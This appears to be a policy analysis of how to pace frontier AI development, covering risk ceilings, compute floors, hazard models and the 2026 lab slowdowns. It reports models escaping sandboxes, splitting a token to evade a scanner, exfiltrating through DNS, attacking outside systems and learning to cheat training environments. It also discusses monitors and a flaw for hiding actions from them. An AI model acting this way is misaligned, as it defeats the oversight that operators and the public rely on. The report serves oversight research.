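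Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a problem beyond late tests. They argue that judging models one by one is bound to fail because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. This is a serious objection to a power to block models that fail a test. It applies less to the minimum wait, which holds whatever the tests find, but it suggests that the wait would be better spent on repairs and security than on tests that nobody knows how to interpret.

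### Who would hold the power

Industry critics worry more about the agency than about the waiting period. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and he expects established companies to write the rules and shut others out. The theorems don't address this concern, because they assume a regulator that wants what is best for society.

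In August, David Sacks had attacked an earlier proposal for an AI regulator as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would be stuck in a queue for tests while China won, since aviation and drug regulators take years to approve a product. A fixed waiting period avoids the queue because every company knows the day it ends, but giving the regulator power to extend the period brings the queue back. Congress could limit that power by requiring written reasons for each extension and allowing a quick appeal to a court, though both would take up the regulator's and the company's time.

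Accused of wanting to shut out competitors, Amodei says Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) counters that sample legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists reportedly counts a model as frontier if its training took 10^25 arithmetic operations. Today's leading models take about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The waiting period would rarely affect a model that far behind, because it applies only to significantly greater capabilities. The other duties could still apply to many smaller developers, so the threshold should be higher.

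Hot Air also argues that the outside auditors are too close to Anthropic, through funding and personal ties, to be independent. Such ties are a reason to have a public body choose and pay the evaluators. They matter less for a fixed waiting period than for any rule that depends on an evaluator's verdict.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have backed, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's plan would allow blocking at a much lower threshold, and Amodei promises to make passing such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests that somebody test Anthropic's commitment by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking the company whether it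 supports it.

Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Freedom Bunker concludes that a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up a large share of any company's lead. A legal wait would change little among American companies, because it would bind them all, but it would shrink their lead over Chinese rivals by an amount that depends on how much work continues during the wait. If the wait stretched each model generation from 120 days to 150, the American leader would lose about 73 days a year, and a six-month lead would last about two and a half years. If all work stopped for 90 days per generation, the same lead would last about 14 months. Both estimates assume a six-month American lead, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index.

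If both sides waited, they would avoid this drawback, and there is some common ground for doing so. China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. Yet in September, 33 researchers from ByteDance and several Chinese institutions published a road map for achieving such self-improvement. A mutual wait would also require each side to verify how the other used its newest models inside the laboratory.

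Legal liability could partly replace a speed limit without giving an agency power over the schedule. In the two-period example, a firm that had to pay for more than 39 percent of the harm would choose the single step even without a cap. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, but think liability is not enough by itself. It works only when the company can pay, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than the company is worth.

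## Risk ceilings, compute shares and deadlines

Since no company could pay for a catastrophe, a government may want to limit the chance of one in advance. It could cap the risk directly or cap something easier to check, such as the share of compute that goes into stronger models. Either way, it will probably also want to promise that the cap won't delay development long enough for a foreign rival to take the lead. Whether it can keep both the cap and that promise depends largely on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

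### Four rules and what inspectors would have to see

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four possible rules for American companies. The forecasting group spent most of a week on them and calls them tentative. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

| Rule | What it requires | What an inspector must see | Ways round it |
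|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computation serves outside customers | That none of it trains or improves models | Stockpiling data for later training |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of computation for customers and 25 percent for published safety research | What each part of the computation is doing, and that the safety work is public | Buying training data that customers generated with the model; passing off capability work as safety work |
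| Model lag | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which model did which work, and whether the work counts as AI research | Calling AI research something else |
| Risk ceiling | Less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | Pressing assessors for low estimates |

A pause is the simplest rule to check, but the group sees it as a stopgap. Compute floors would let training resume on the remaining 5 percent of a company's computation. Safety research is hard to tell from capability research, since most projects contain some of each. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to make its models stronger would pay the full cost of work that benefits its competitors. However, researchers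 may avoid using secret production code in experiments they have to publish, which would make their work less relevant to the most advanced models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 percent and raising it once the arrangement works.

The model lag has little effect if AI barely speeds up research and a large effect if AI speeds it up a lot, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid lose little by accepting the lag. The lag also postpones the day when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims.

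The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best of the four rules if assessors can apply it well. A company under a ceiling gains from anything that reduces danger, such as a safer design that is ten times less efficient, while a company under compute floors gets no credit for choosing that design.

### Where the 1 percent comes from

The 1 percent figure comes from a worked example. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at virtually all mental work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover during those months at 75 percent. It thinks a ceiling could lower that chance to about 40 percent with the United States still ahead of China. Split among three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

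Hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, adds up over time, and

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)

A 40 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Divided among three companies over 18 months, that is 0.95 percent per company per month, which matches the group's figure. If the ceiling stretched the period to 30 months, keeping the chance at 40 percent would require an average of 0.57 percent per company per month. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent monthly hazard for 30 months would together have a 59 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

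The group concedes that even 1 percent is in one sense enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### A model of danger and safety research

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns this example into a model. Danger comes from two sources. *State hazard* comes from running a model, so it accrues every month. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which reduces both:

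hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. In the main version of the model, knowledge gained by studying an early AI model protects every later one equally well.

At full speed, a company uses half its computation for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for customers, and its total computation doubles every six months. Extra computation speeds up safety research, but with diminishing returns. Moving all computation into safety research multiplies its usual share by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

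Gan derives a working value for the unknown productivity of safety research from the group's judgment that a ceiling would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He treats the ceiling as an initial 12-month pause during which computation stays constant. To match the group's judgment, the pause must reduce total hazard from 1.39 to 0.51. The pause itself adds about 0.02, so a year of safety research must bring later hazard down to about 36 percent of what it would have been. That is a reduction of 8.3 percent a month at the usual share. He calls this the fitted productivity and then asks what happens if the true figure is lower.

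### The least time a ceiling needs

However a company arranges its work, its final model must be under the ceiling when it arrives. Step hazard can only add to the danger, so at a minimum the company needs enough safety knowledge to bring the final model's state hazard down to the ceiling. It cannot learn faster than it would with all its computation in safety research. Therefore

minimum time = ln(final state hazard / ceiling) / fastest learning per month

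In the scenario, the final model's state hazard without any safety knowledge is 2.82 a month. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 0.016 a month for each of three companies. The final hazard is 57 times the industry ceiling, so the company has to halve it 5.8 times. If the company uses all its computation for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or about 17 months in total.

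The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Adding that year to the 18 months of full-speed development gives a deadline of 30 months. The minimum time under the risk ceiling is 17.2 months at the fitted value for safety research productivity, and it rises in inverse proportion as productivity falls. If productivity is below 0.57 (17.2 / 30) of the fitted value, the minimum time exceeds 30 months and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

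Tightening the ceiling adds relatively little time because the formula uses a logarithm. At the fitted productivity, a ceiling ten times lower would add about 10 months, for a total of 27. But the company would then miss the deadline if productivity were just 11% below the fitted value.

These results are sensitive to the group's original guess. If it had expected a ceiling to cut the risk to 50 percent instead of 40, the same fitting method would give a reduction of 5.8 percent a month, and the minimum time under an unchanged ceiling would be about 22 months.

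### Learn, then replay

The minimum leaves no computation for developing the final model, so Gan looks for a plan that a company could carry out. In this plan, the company puts all its computation into safety research for the first 12 months. By then it has four times as much computation as at the start, so an eighth of it equals half of the original amount. The company can then follow the original development schedule exactly a year late and put the remaining seven eighths into safety research.

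Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The plan needs more than the 0.57 minimum mainly because the company is still advancing when it reaches the final model. At that point, step hazard equals state hazard, so the company needs one more halving. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value, nobody knows whether any plan would work.

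At the fitted productivity, full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and the plan would reduce that to 2 percent. At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance.

The plan reduces the value customers receive over five years by 13 percent. The loss is this small only because most of the value comes late, when models are stronger and computation is more plentiful. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and a company that sold nothing for that long would need outside funding to keep buying chips. The plan depends on the company's computation continuing to grow, which Gan assumes without accounting for financing.

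With better evidence about productivity, customers would lose less under the promise. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a company could learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computation. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, but still about half of the value in the first two years. The chance of catastrophe at the fitted productivity would be 8 percent instead of 2 percent.

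All this depends on knowledge gained early still protecting later models. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose over the period, the plan would need 1.07 times the fitted productivity. A regulator would want to know how well methods developed on today's models work on much stronger ones. Companies could begin to test this by applying each old method unchanged to every new model.

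### Why slowing alone can add danger

A company that takes 30 months instead of 18 to reach the same capability faces the same step hazard, but it spends more months running dangerous models. Only knowledge gained in the extra time can offset the added risk. If safety research achieved nothing, compute floors that used up the year's delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario. A model lag would raise it by 16.8 points, because most of its delay comes late, when models are most dangerous.

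For a short pause after which development resumes on its old schedule, the trade-off is

hazard saved per month of pause = monthly learning × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current model

At the start of the full-speed schedule, with safety research at its usual share, a month of pause adds 0.002 of hazard and saves 0.119. As the company advances, a pause adds more hazard because the current model is more dangerous, and saves less because less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. By month 15.9 of 18, a pause no longer saves more hazard than it adds.

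Because computation grows over time, a company that pauses early and then returns to full effort has more of it when it resumes, so it gets through the most dangerous stages faster. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a one-year pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, while one that began after month 12.8 would raise it. The benefit disappears if moving through those stages faster makes each step more dangerous, but Gan assumes in the main model that it does not.

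The next table shows the percentage chance of catastrophe under rules that each delay development by at most a year. Hazards are scaled so that the chance at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | At the fitted productivity | At a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75 | 75 |
| Compute floors | 16 | 60 |
| Pause, with research computation moved to safety | 20 | 54 |
| Pause, with all computation serving customers | 63 | 69 |
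| Model lag | 68 | 87 |
| Risk ceiling | 65 | over 99 |

The ceiling does badly because the simulated company runs at full speed until it reaches the limit, then slows just enough to stay there, so it spends many months at the highest hazard the rule allows. The learn-then-replay plan keeps to the same ceiling at the fitted productivity and leaves a 2 percent risk instead of 65 percent. Total risk can therefore vary widely under the same monthly ceiling. Over 30 months, this ceiling would allow up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. A regulator that wants to limit the total should also set a risk budget for the whole period, which Gan mentions as an alternative.

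The AI Futures Project would slow down late, when AI systems are smart enough to help with safety research, and objects that fixed compute shares add most of the extra time early. Gan's variations partly support this view. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, or if its results scale with total computation, a risk ceiling reduces risk slightly more than any other rule he tests. But compute floors come close in both cases. They also lower risk in all ten versions of the technology he tests, while the ceiling raises it in four. A government unsure how safety research will develop therefore has good reason to start with floors.

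### What changes if the danger is lower

The numbers so far combine one group's judgments with Gan's own assumptions. He notes that other estimates are lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent.

Gan reruns the scenario at lower risks and reduces the ceiling in proportion. The minimum time stays at 17 months because the final hazard is still 57 times the ceiling. The last two columns below extend his equations to calculate the risk that remains under learn-then-replay at a productivity of 0.69, and the minimum time if the government keeps the original ceiling.

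| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Matching ceiling, per company per month | Chance after learn-then-replay | Minimum time if the ceiling stays at 1.6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 1.6 percent | 8 percent | 17 months |
| 25 percent | 0.34 percent | 1.7 percent | 11 months |
| 10 percent | 0.12 percent | 0.6 percent | 6 months |
| 5 percent | 0.06 percent | 0.3 percent | 3 months |

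Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent would give up the same 13 percent of five-year services as someone who puts it at 75 percent, but would reduce the risk by less than 5 percentage points instead of 67. They could reasonably reject the plan even if they accepted every equation. With the original ceiling, they would need only three months of learning at the fitted productivity, but would be promising much less.

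The loss of services depends even more on how long development takes. If the full-speed period lasted 36 months instead of 18, learn-then-replay would reduce the services delivered over five years by 43 percent, because customers would wait four years.

### Rivals and agreements that expire

A deadline represents a rival only crudely, so *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival that starts six months behind the leader and keeps racing. About 81 percent of the rival's initial progress comes from copying the leader, so it slows as it catches up and takes 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped.

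If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. It rises to 97 percent if only the leader adopts the risk ceiling, and to 87 percent if only the leader adopts the model lag. Both policies slow the leader late, so the rival can draw close while its own models are highly dangerous. Compute floors still lower the chance to 41 percent, and a year's pause with safety research lowers it to 29 percent. But these results assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. If the danger continues until both have finished, the chance is 99 percent with racing and 94 percent even with the pause.

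A two-year mutual pause would lower the chance to 7 percent if both countries complied and the first to finish ended the danger. But the pause becomes harder to sustain because each side keeps adding computation while it waits. A rival that secretly restarted on the first day would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. If it restarted after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months, even though the visible gap in capability hadn't changed.

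With less time to respond, the other country needs more monitoring to make cheating unattractive:

monitoring needed = temptation to cheat / time to respond

In Gan's example the temptation is 0.383, so monitoring must be able to detect a secret programme at a rate of 0.032 a month at the start and 0.067 after two years. The countries gain too little from cooperating to justify a rate above 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit after 18.9 months, when the time to respond has fallen to 6.9 months. A verified commitment to equal safety research extends the agreement to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Monitoring at the minimum rate makes cheating not worth the risk, but about two in three secret attempts would still succeed.

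Gan's values for survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates only illustrate the mechanism, and they change greatly with the inputs. A rival with as much computation as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original cost of monitoring. If the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the countries would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only a few days. An agreement is therefore hardest to sustain between close rivals who are not very afraid of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's own plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause, which would need a lower monitoring cost or a greater shared fear of catastrophe than this example assumes.

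### Pacing only when a threshold is crossed

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would avoid a general slowdown unless the evidence called for one. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that a decision to slow AI "should not be taken lightly", because stronger models could bring economic growth and new cures. They propose conditional pacing, in which the government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computation and staff into spreading existing AI through the economy or making further automation safer, through safer models or a society better able to withstand attacks.

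Such pacing could still allow AI to improve much faster than it does now. Fist and colleagues mainly want to prevent leaps like Claude Mythos's in hacking ability from happening every week or day. People who doubt the danger can accept the rule more easily than compute floors, because it restricts companies little unless they cross a threshold. But because it depends on thresholds, it does nothing about a danger that nobody anticipated.

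The two permitted uses differ greatly if the danger is a loss of control. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe with a year's pause is 63 percent when all the computation goes to customers and 20 percent when the research share goes to safety. Spreading AI more widely may help hospitals or software defenders, and Gan's model doesn't count those benefits, but it does little to make the next AI model safer. Under a threshold for loss of control, resources should therefore go to safety research, while under a threshold for hacking, some might reasonably go to defenders.

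Each threshold also needs a safety margin. Fist and colleagues assume that AI software abilities double about every seven months, so a margin based on their figure would be too small if METR's estimates of faster doubling for recent models are right.

### Can assessors measure 1 percent a month?

A safe record can't show that a company is under a 1 percent ceiling. By the rule of three, a regulator would need 300 company-months without a catastrophe to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the monthly risk is at most 1 percent. Three companies would take more than eight years to accumulate that many months, and would replace their models many times in that time.

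Assessors would have to build the estimate from parts instead. Suppose they estimate a 20 percent chance that a company's best model tries to escape control in a given month, a 10 percent chance that safeguards miss the attempt, and a 50 percent chance that a missed attempt becomes irreversible. Multiplying these gives a 1 percent risk for the month. If each number could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true risk could be from 0.125 to 8 percent.

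Assessors also start from very different views of the danger. Spread evenly over 18 months and three companies, a 75 percent full-speed risk works out to 2.6 percent per company per month, and a 5 percent risk to 0.1 percent. The AI Futures Project would combine several assessors' estimates in a weighted average. If one assessor of each kind gets equal weight, the average is 1.3 percent and the company has to slow down. If the government adds a second assessor with the lower estimate, the average falls to 0.9 percent and the company may carry on. Whoever chooses the assessors could therefore decide the result, even if the company's models stay the same.

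They would also have to agree on what they are estimating. The AI Futures Project points out that a takeover could happen in many small steps. An early marker, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, leaves governments some time to act but is harder to agree on. A marker such as a billion deaths is clear but comes too late to serve as a warning.

Nobody has shown that assessors can produce such numbers reliably. The group's closest existing example is a risk report by METR, which contains no numerical estimates, and Anthropic describes its own models' risk only in words such as "low". The group also expects companies to press assessors for favourable judgments, and worries that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it dislikes. Bias in these judgments would be harder to prove than a false report about how a company used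 its chips.

The productivity of safety research is no easier to measure, though Gan's results depend on it. Apollo Research found a drop in falsified data between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but did not take it as substantial evidence of alignment, partly because Astra often recognised the tests. Taken at face value, the drop is nearly eight halvings in one generation, more than Gan's entire scenario requires. A regulator that treated such results as a fall in hazard would greatly overestimate how much time safety research had saved.

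Risk estimates are too uncertain for a 1 percent ceiling to be the only limit on a company. Assessors may be better at judging whether a company's risk has risen since their last visit, or which of two safeguards reduces it more, because many of their errors would affect both sides of the comparison. A government could put compute floors into law, since inspectors can check them, and tighten them when most assessors agree the danger is growing. Each assessor should publish the separate probabilities behind an estimate so others can see which one changed and why.

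## Deciding when to slow down and when to resume

In the slowdowns of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop, what to keep running and when to start again. No law or inspector ordered them to slow down. Both companies later described what they had done in enough detail to compare the cases.

### The slowdowns of 2026

Most of the table comes from the companies' own posts, including OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports the end of OpenAI's September pause, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* covers Anthropic's delay of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The information about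 the shelved model comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Slowdown | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Condition for resuming | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model (disclosed 20 July) | It got round security limits in internal use | Staff access to it | Work on the model and its safeguards | Not published | A replay test of new safeguards | OpenAI |
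| OpenAI's summer pause | The attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Research that met new controls | Two weeks | Stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's largest run | The attack, and signs of Astra's hacking ability | That run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | A higher safety and security standard | OpenAI |
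| OpenAI's September pause | An internal model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Public products | 11 days, to 1 October | Break-out tests and repairs | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Its planned October release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | None reported | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Break-ins during hacking tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Other training | Several weeks for the training environments | New monitoring, and rules for outside testers | Anthropic |
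| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No incident; a higher internal standard | Pretraining of the next model | Sales of existing models | At least six weeks, to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic |

These were partial slowdowns. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping. OpenAI launched dots, its always-on agents, on 29 September, two days before it resumed training. It had reason to treat research and products differently, since models in the laboratory may be only partly aligned and researchers deliberately put them under adverse conditions. But the September pause slowed scaling while the deployment rate rose.

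### OpenAI's summer slowdown

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set one of OpenAI's triggers in advance by requiring safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model with Critical capability. When OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra had reached that level, it began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. The rule did not specify what to halt or for how long. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to decide this as it went, reviewing its research jobs one at a time to see which could safely restart.

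OpenAI had already dealt with a milder version of the same problem earlier in the year, when it gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and published the results on GitHub, as the benchmark's instructions asked. Another time, a scanner blocked the model for using an access token, so the model split the token into disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

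OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of earlier failures to test the new safeguards. OpenAI reported that they caught "considerably more" and that everything they missed was of low severity, but gave no figures. One missed command would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if it had not timed out. The damage would have been limited, so the rating may be fair. Still, a restart test should grade actions by what they could have done, or people will treat near misses as reassurance, as NASA did.

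OpenAI published this account on 20 July, saying it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks before. The same day, it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The attack came from a hacking test, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and major training runs. During the earlier pause, OpenAI had fixed the problem where staff noticed it but left a related area vulnerable.

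In the summer slowdown, OpenAI went further than fixing the one route the agents had used. It added continuous monitoring, isolated risky work more strictly from the internet, and moved safety research into the new environments first. Much of this shortened monitoring lag in general.

The condition for restarting the largest run was harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI wrote that it had set higher standards, but did not publish a score that the run had to meet. It did publish results from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts, so outsiders cannot calculate how high Astra's true rate might be. The restarted run was also for future versions of Astra, which could behave differently from the version tested.

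On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an incident tested the new safeguards. An internal research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It found that a misconfigured DNS service, which looks up internet addresses, would pass the model's messages to the outside, and it used the service to send questions to a public chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes. But the automatic stop failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

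Fifteen minutes is much faster than the week that OpenAI took in July, according to Fortune, though a single detected case doesn't show anything about the cases a monitor misses. Most of the remaining delay was in stopping the run, which is easier to fix because a company can rehearse it. The company could trigger the automatic stop on harmless runs every week and not start a large run until the stop had worked a set number of times.

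### How the September pause ended

OpenAI used the pause to close the way out its model had found and to look for others. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of isolated copies of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings. These let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet.

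A break-out test is a better restart condition than a general promise of stronger security, because the safeguards can fail it. But the result OpenAI reported leaves some risks open. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. There may still be difficult routes, or easy ones that a monitor would notice. Those easy routes are tolerable only if a person or program stops the run in time.

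OpenAI also made changes when it resumed training. It abandoned training of the model that had used the DNS fault, and now trains frontier models on stored web pages, without access to the live internet. It says it will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access but, as Diario TI points out, it does not specify which safeguards. OpenAI will therefore have no published standard for judging any later proposal to lift the restriction.

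### Anthropic's delay until January

Anthropic's delay is unusual because no accident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining of the next model would move from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone who steals them has the model. Acting before an incident avoids waiting for reports of harm. Before pretraining is also a better time to find a flaw in the training plan, because all later training builds on the pretrained model.

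Outsiders had no published trigger from which to predict the delay, and they can't check when it should end, because Anthropic will extend it if "not satisfied" with its progress. The company set firmer conditions in the spring, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The criteria were internal, but an inspector could at least have checked the results against them.

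Even those criteria could cover only the dangers Anthropic had thought of. Anthropic admits that its spring effort overlooked the risks in evaluations, especially those run by outside testers, during which its models broke into other organisations' systems. It added in a later post that audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for it, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

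*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work during the current delay. The company has also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make a model harder to monitor. This assessment could prevent an increase in monitoring lag, which repairs made after an incident cannot do.

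Anthropic says it has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number reflects effort, but the number still unfixed matters more. A company could estimate it by having two teams search separately. Suppose one finds 600 flaws, the other finds 500, and 300 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of about 1,000. Together the teams found 800, leaving about 200. The estimate would be too low if both teams searched with the same AI model and overlooked the same flaws. Even so, somebody outside the company could check a condition like "fewer than 50 estimated flaws remaining", unlike "satisfied".

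### Why resuming at the old rate can repeat the error

A pause lets safety work catch up, but that work will fall behind again if the company returns to its old pace with the same capacity for checking.

Anthropic faced this problem in spring 2026, when it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Some of the environments rewarded cheating, which could teach a model to cheat. In February, the company had already discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had picked up cheating habits. In April, it froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults.

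Suppose a company creates 100 environments a week and can vet 80. After 20 weeks it has a backlog of 400. A four-week freeze on production reduces the backlog to 80, but if production then resumes at 100 a week, the backlog is back to 400 after another 16 weeks. To prevent this, the company has to vet 100 a week or produce only 80. Anthropic rebuilt its review process during the freeze and required every repaired environment to pass again. Checking became faster, but Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

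Growing computation makes the problem worse, because new chips keep arriving and researchers keep finding better methods while a training run is on hold. At the illustrative rate in Anthropic's policy, effective compute grows ninefold a year, or by 29 percent in six weeks. A 90-day training run postponed by six weeks, from November to January, could then reach the same level in 70 days, so the model would be finished only 22 days late. If research into better methods also stopped during the delay but the supply of chips kept growing, the model would be 31 days late.

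The company could instead train for the full 90 days and get a stronger model than it had planned. The release would come six weeks late, but the model would be as capable as the old trend predicted for the later date. The company would have skipped one model without slowing the trend, and the next model would be a bigger step beyond the last one that testers had studied.

A delay becomes a real slowdown only if the company keeps the run at the size it planned before the pause and spreads it over the original number of days. It can use the extra computation for testing and monitoring. A restart plan should therefore set the size and speed of the next run as well as its date.

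### What embedded evaluators can check

Outside evaluators working inside a company could check whether a halted run had really stopped, where its chips went, which runs the monitors covered and whether the automatic stop worked. They could also check whether the company wrote its restart condition before it saw the results. Even with full access, they couldn't prove that a model is aligned, because the company itself can't establish that with the available tests.

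OpenAI ran a small trial from 21 July to 11 August in which two safety non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to review its AI monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

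Two people found all this in about three weeks, which is a strong argument for letting evaluators in. But the terms were much weaker than the employee-like access Amodei has proposed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive parts, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed, though they expect more transparency in future. The public learned of the findings on 22 October, 72 days after the visit ended.

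OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes three weeks after training resumed. The evaluators examined the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, so their findings do not show how well the expanded version works.

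According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. OpenAI had promised to do the same, and both commitments were voluntary. Companies still worry that evaluators could pass secrets to rivals, but a narrow arrangement would reduce that risk. At the start of a pause, the company could give the evaluators its written condition for resuming, and at the end the evaluators could publish whether it had been met. They would not need to reveal how the safeguards work. The company could still restart against their advice, but others would know.

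### The cost of slowing alone

In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", should set the rules for AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Business Standard describes competition as a coordination problem, because companies might accept a slowdown together but one company would find it hard to sustain alone. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compares the pauses to a yellow flag in motor racing. Drivers slow down because nobody may overtake, but AI companies have no such rule.

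Rivals did keep going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and its most powerful models on 9 November. But OpenAI's two pauses of reinforcement learning totaled only 25 days. Even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped, a rival doubling its capability every 131 days would have gained 14 percent in that time. The companies' summer slowdowns also overlapped, though not by arrangement, which limited the advantage either could gain from the other's slowdown.

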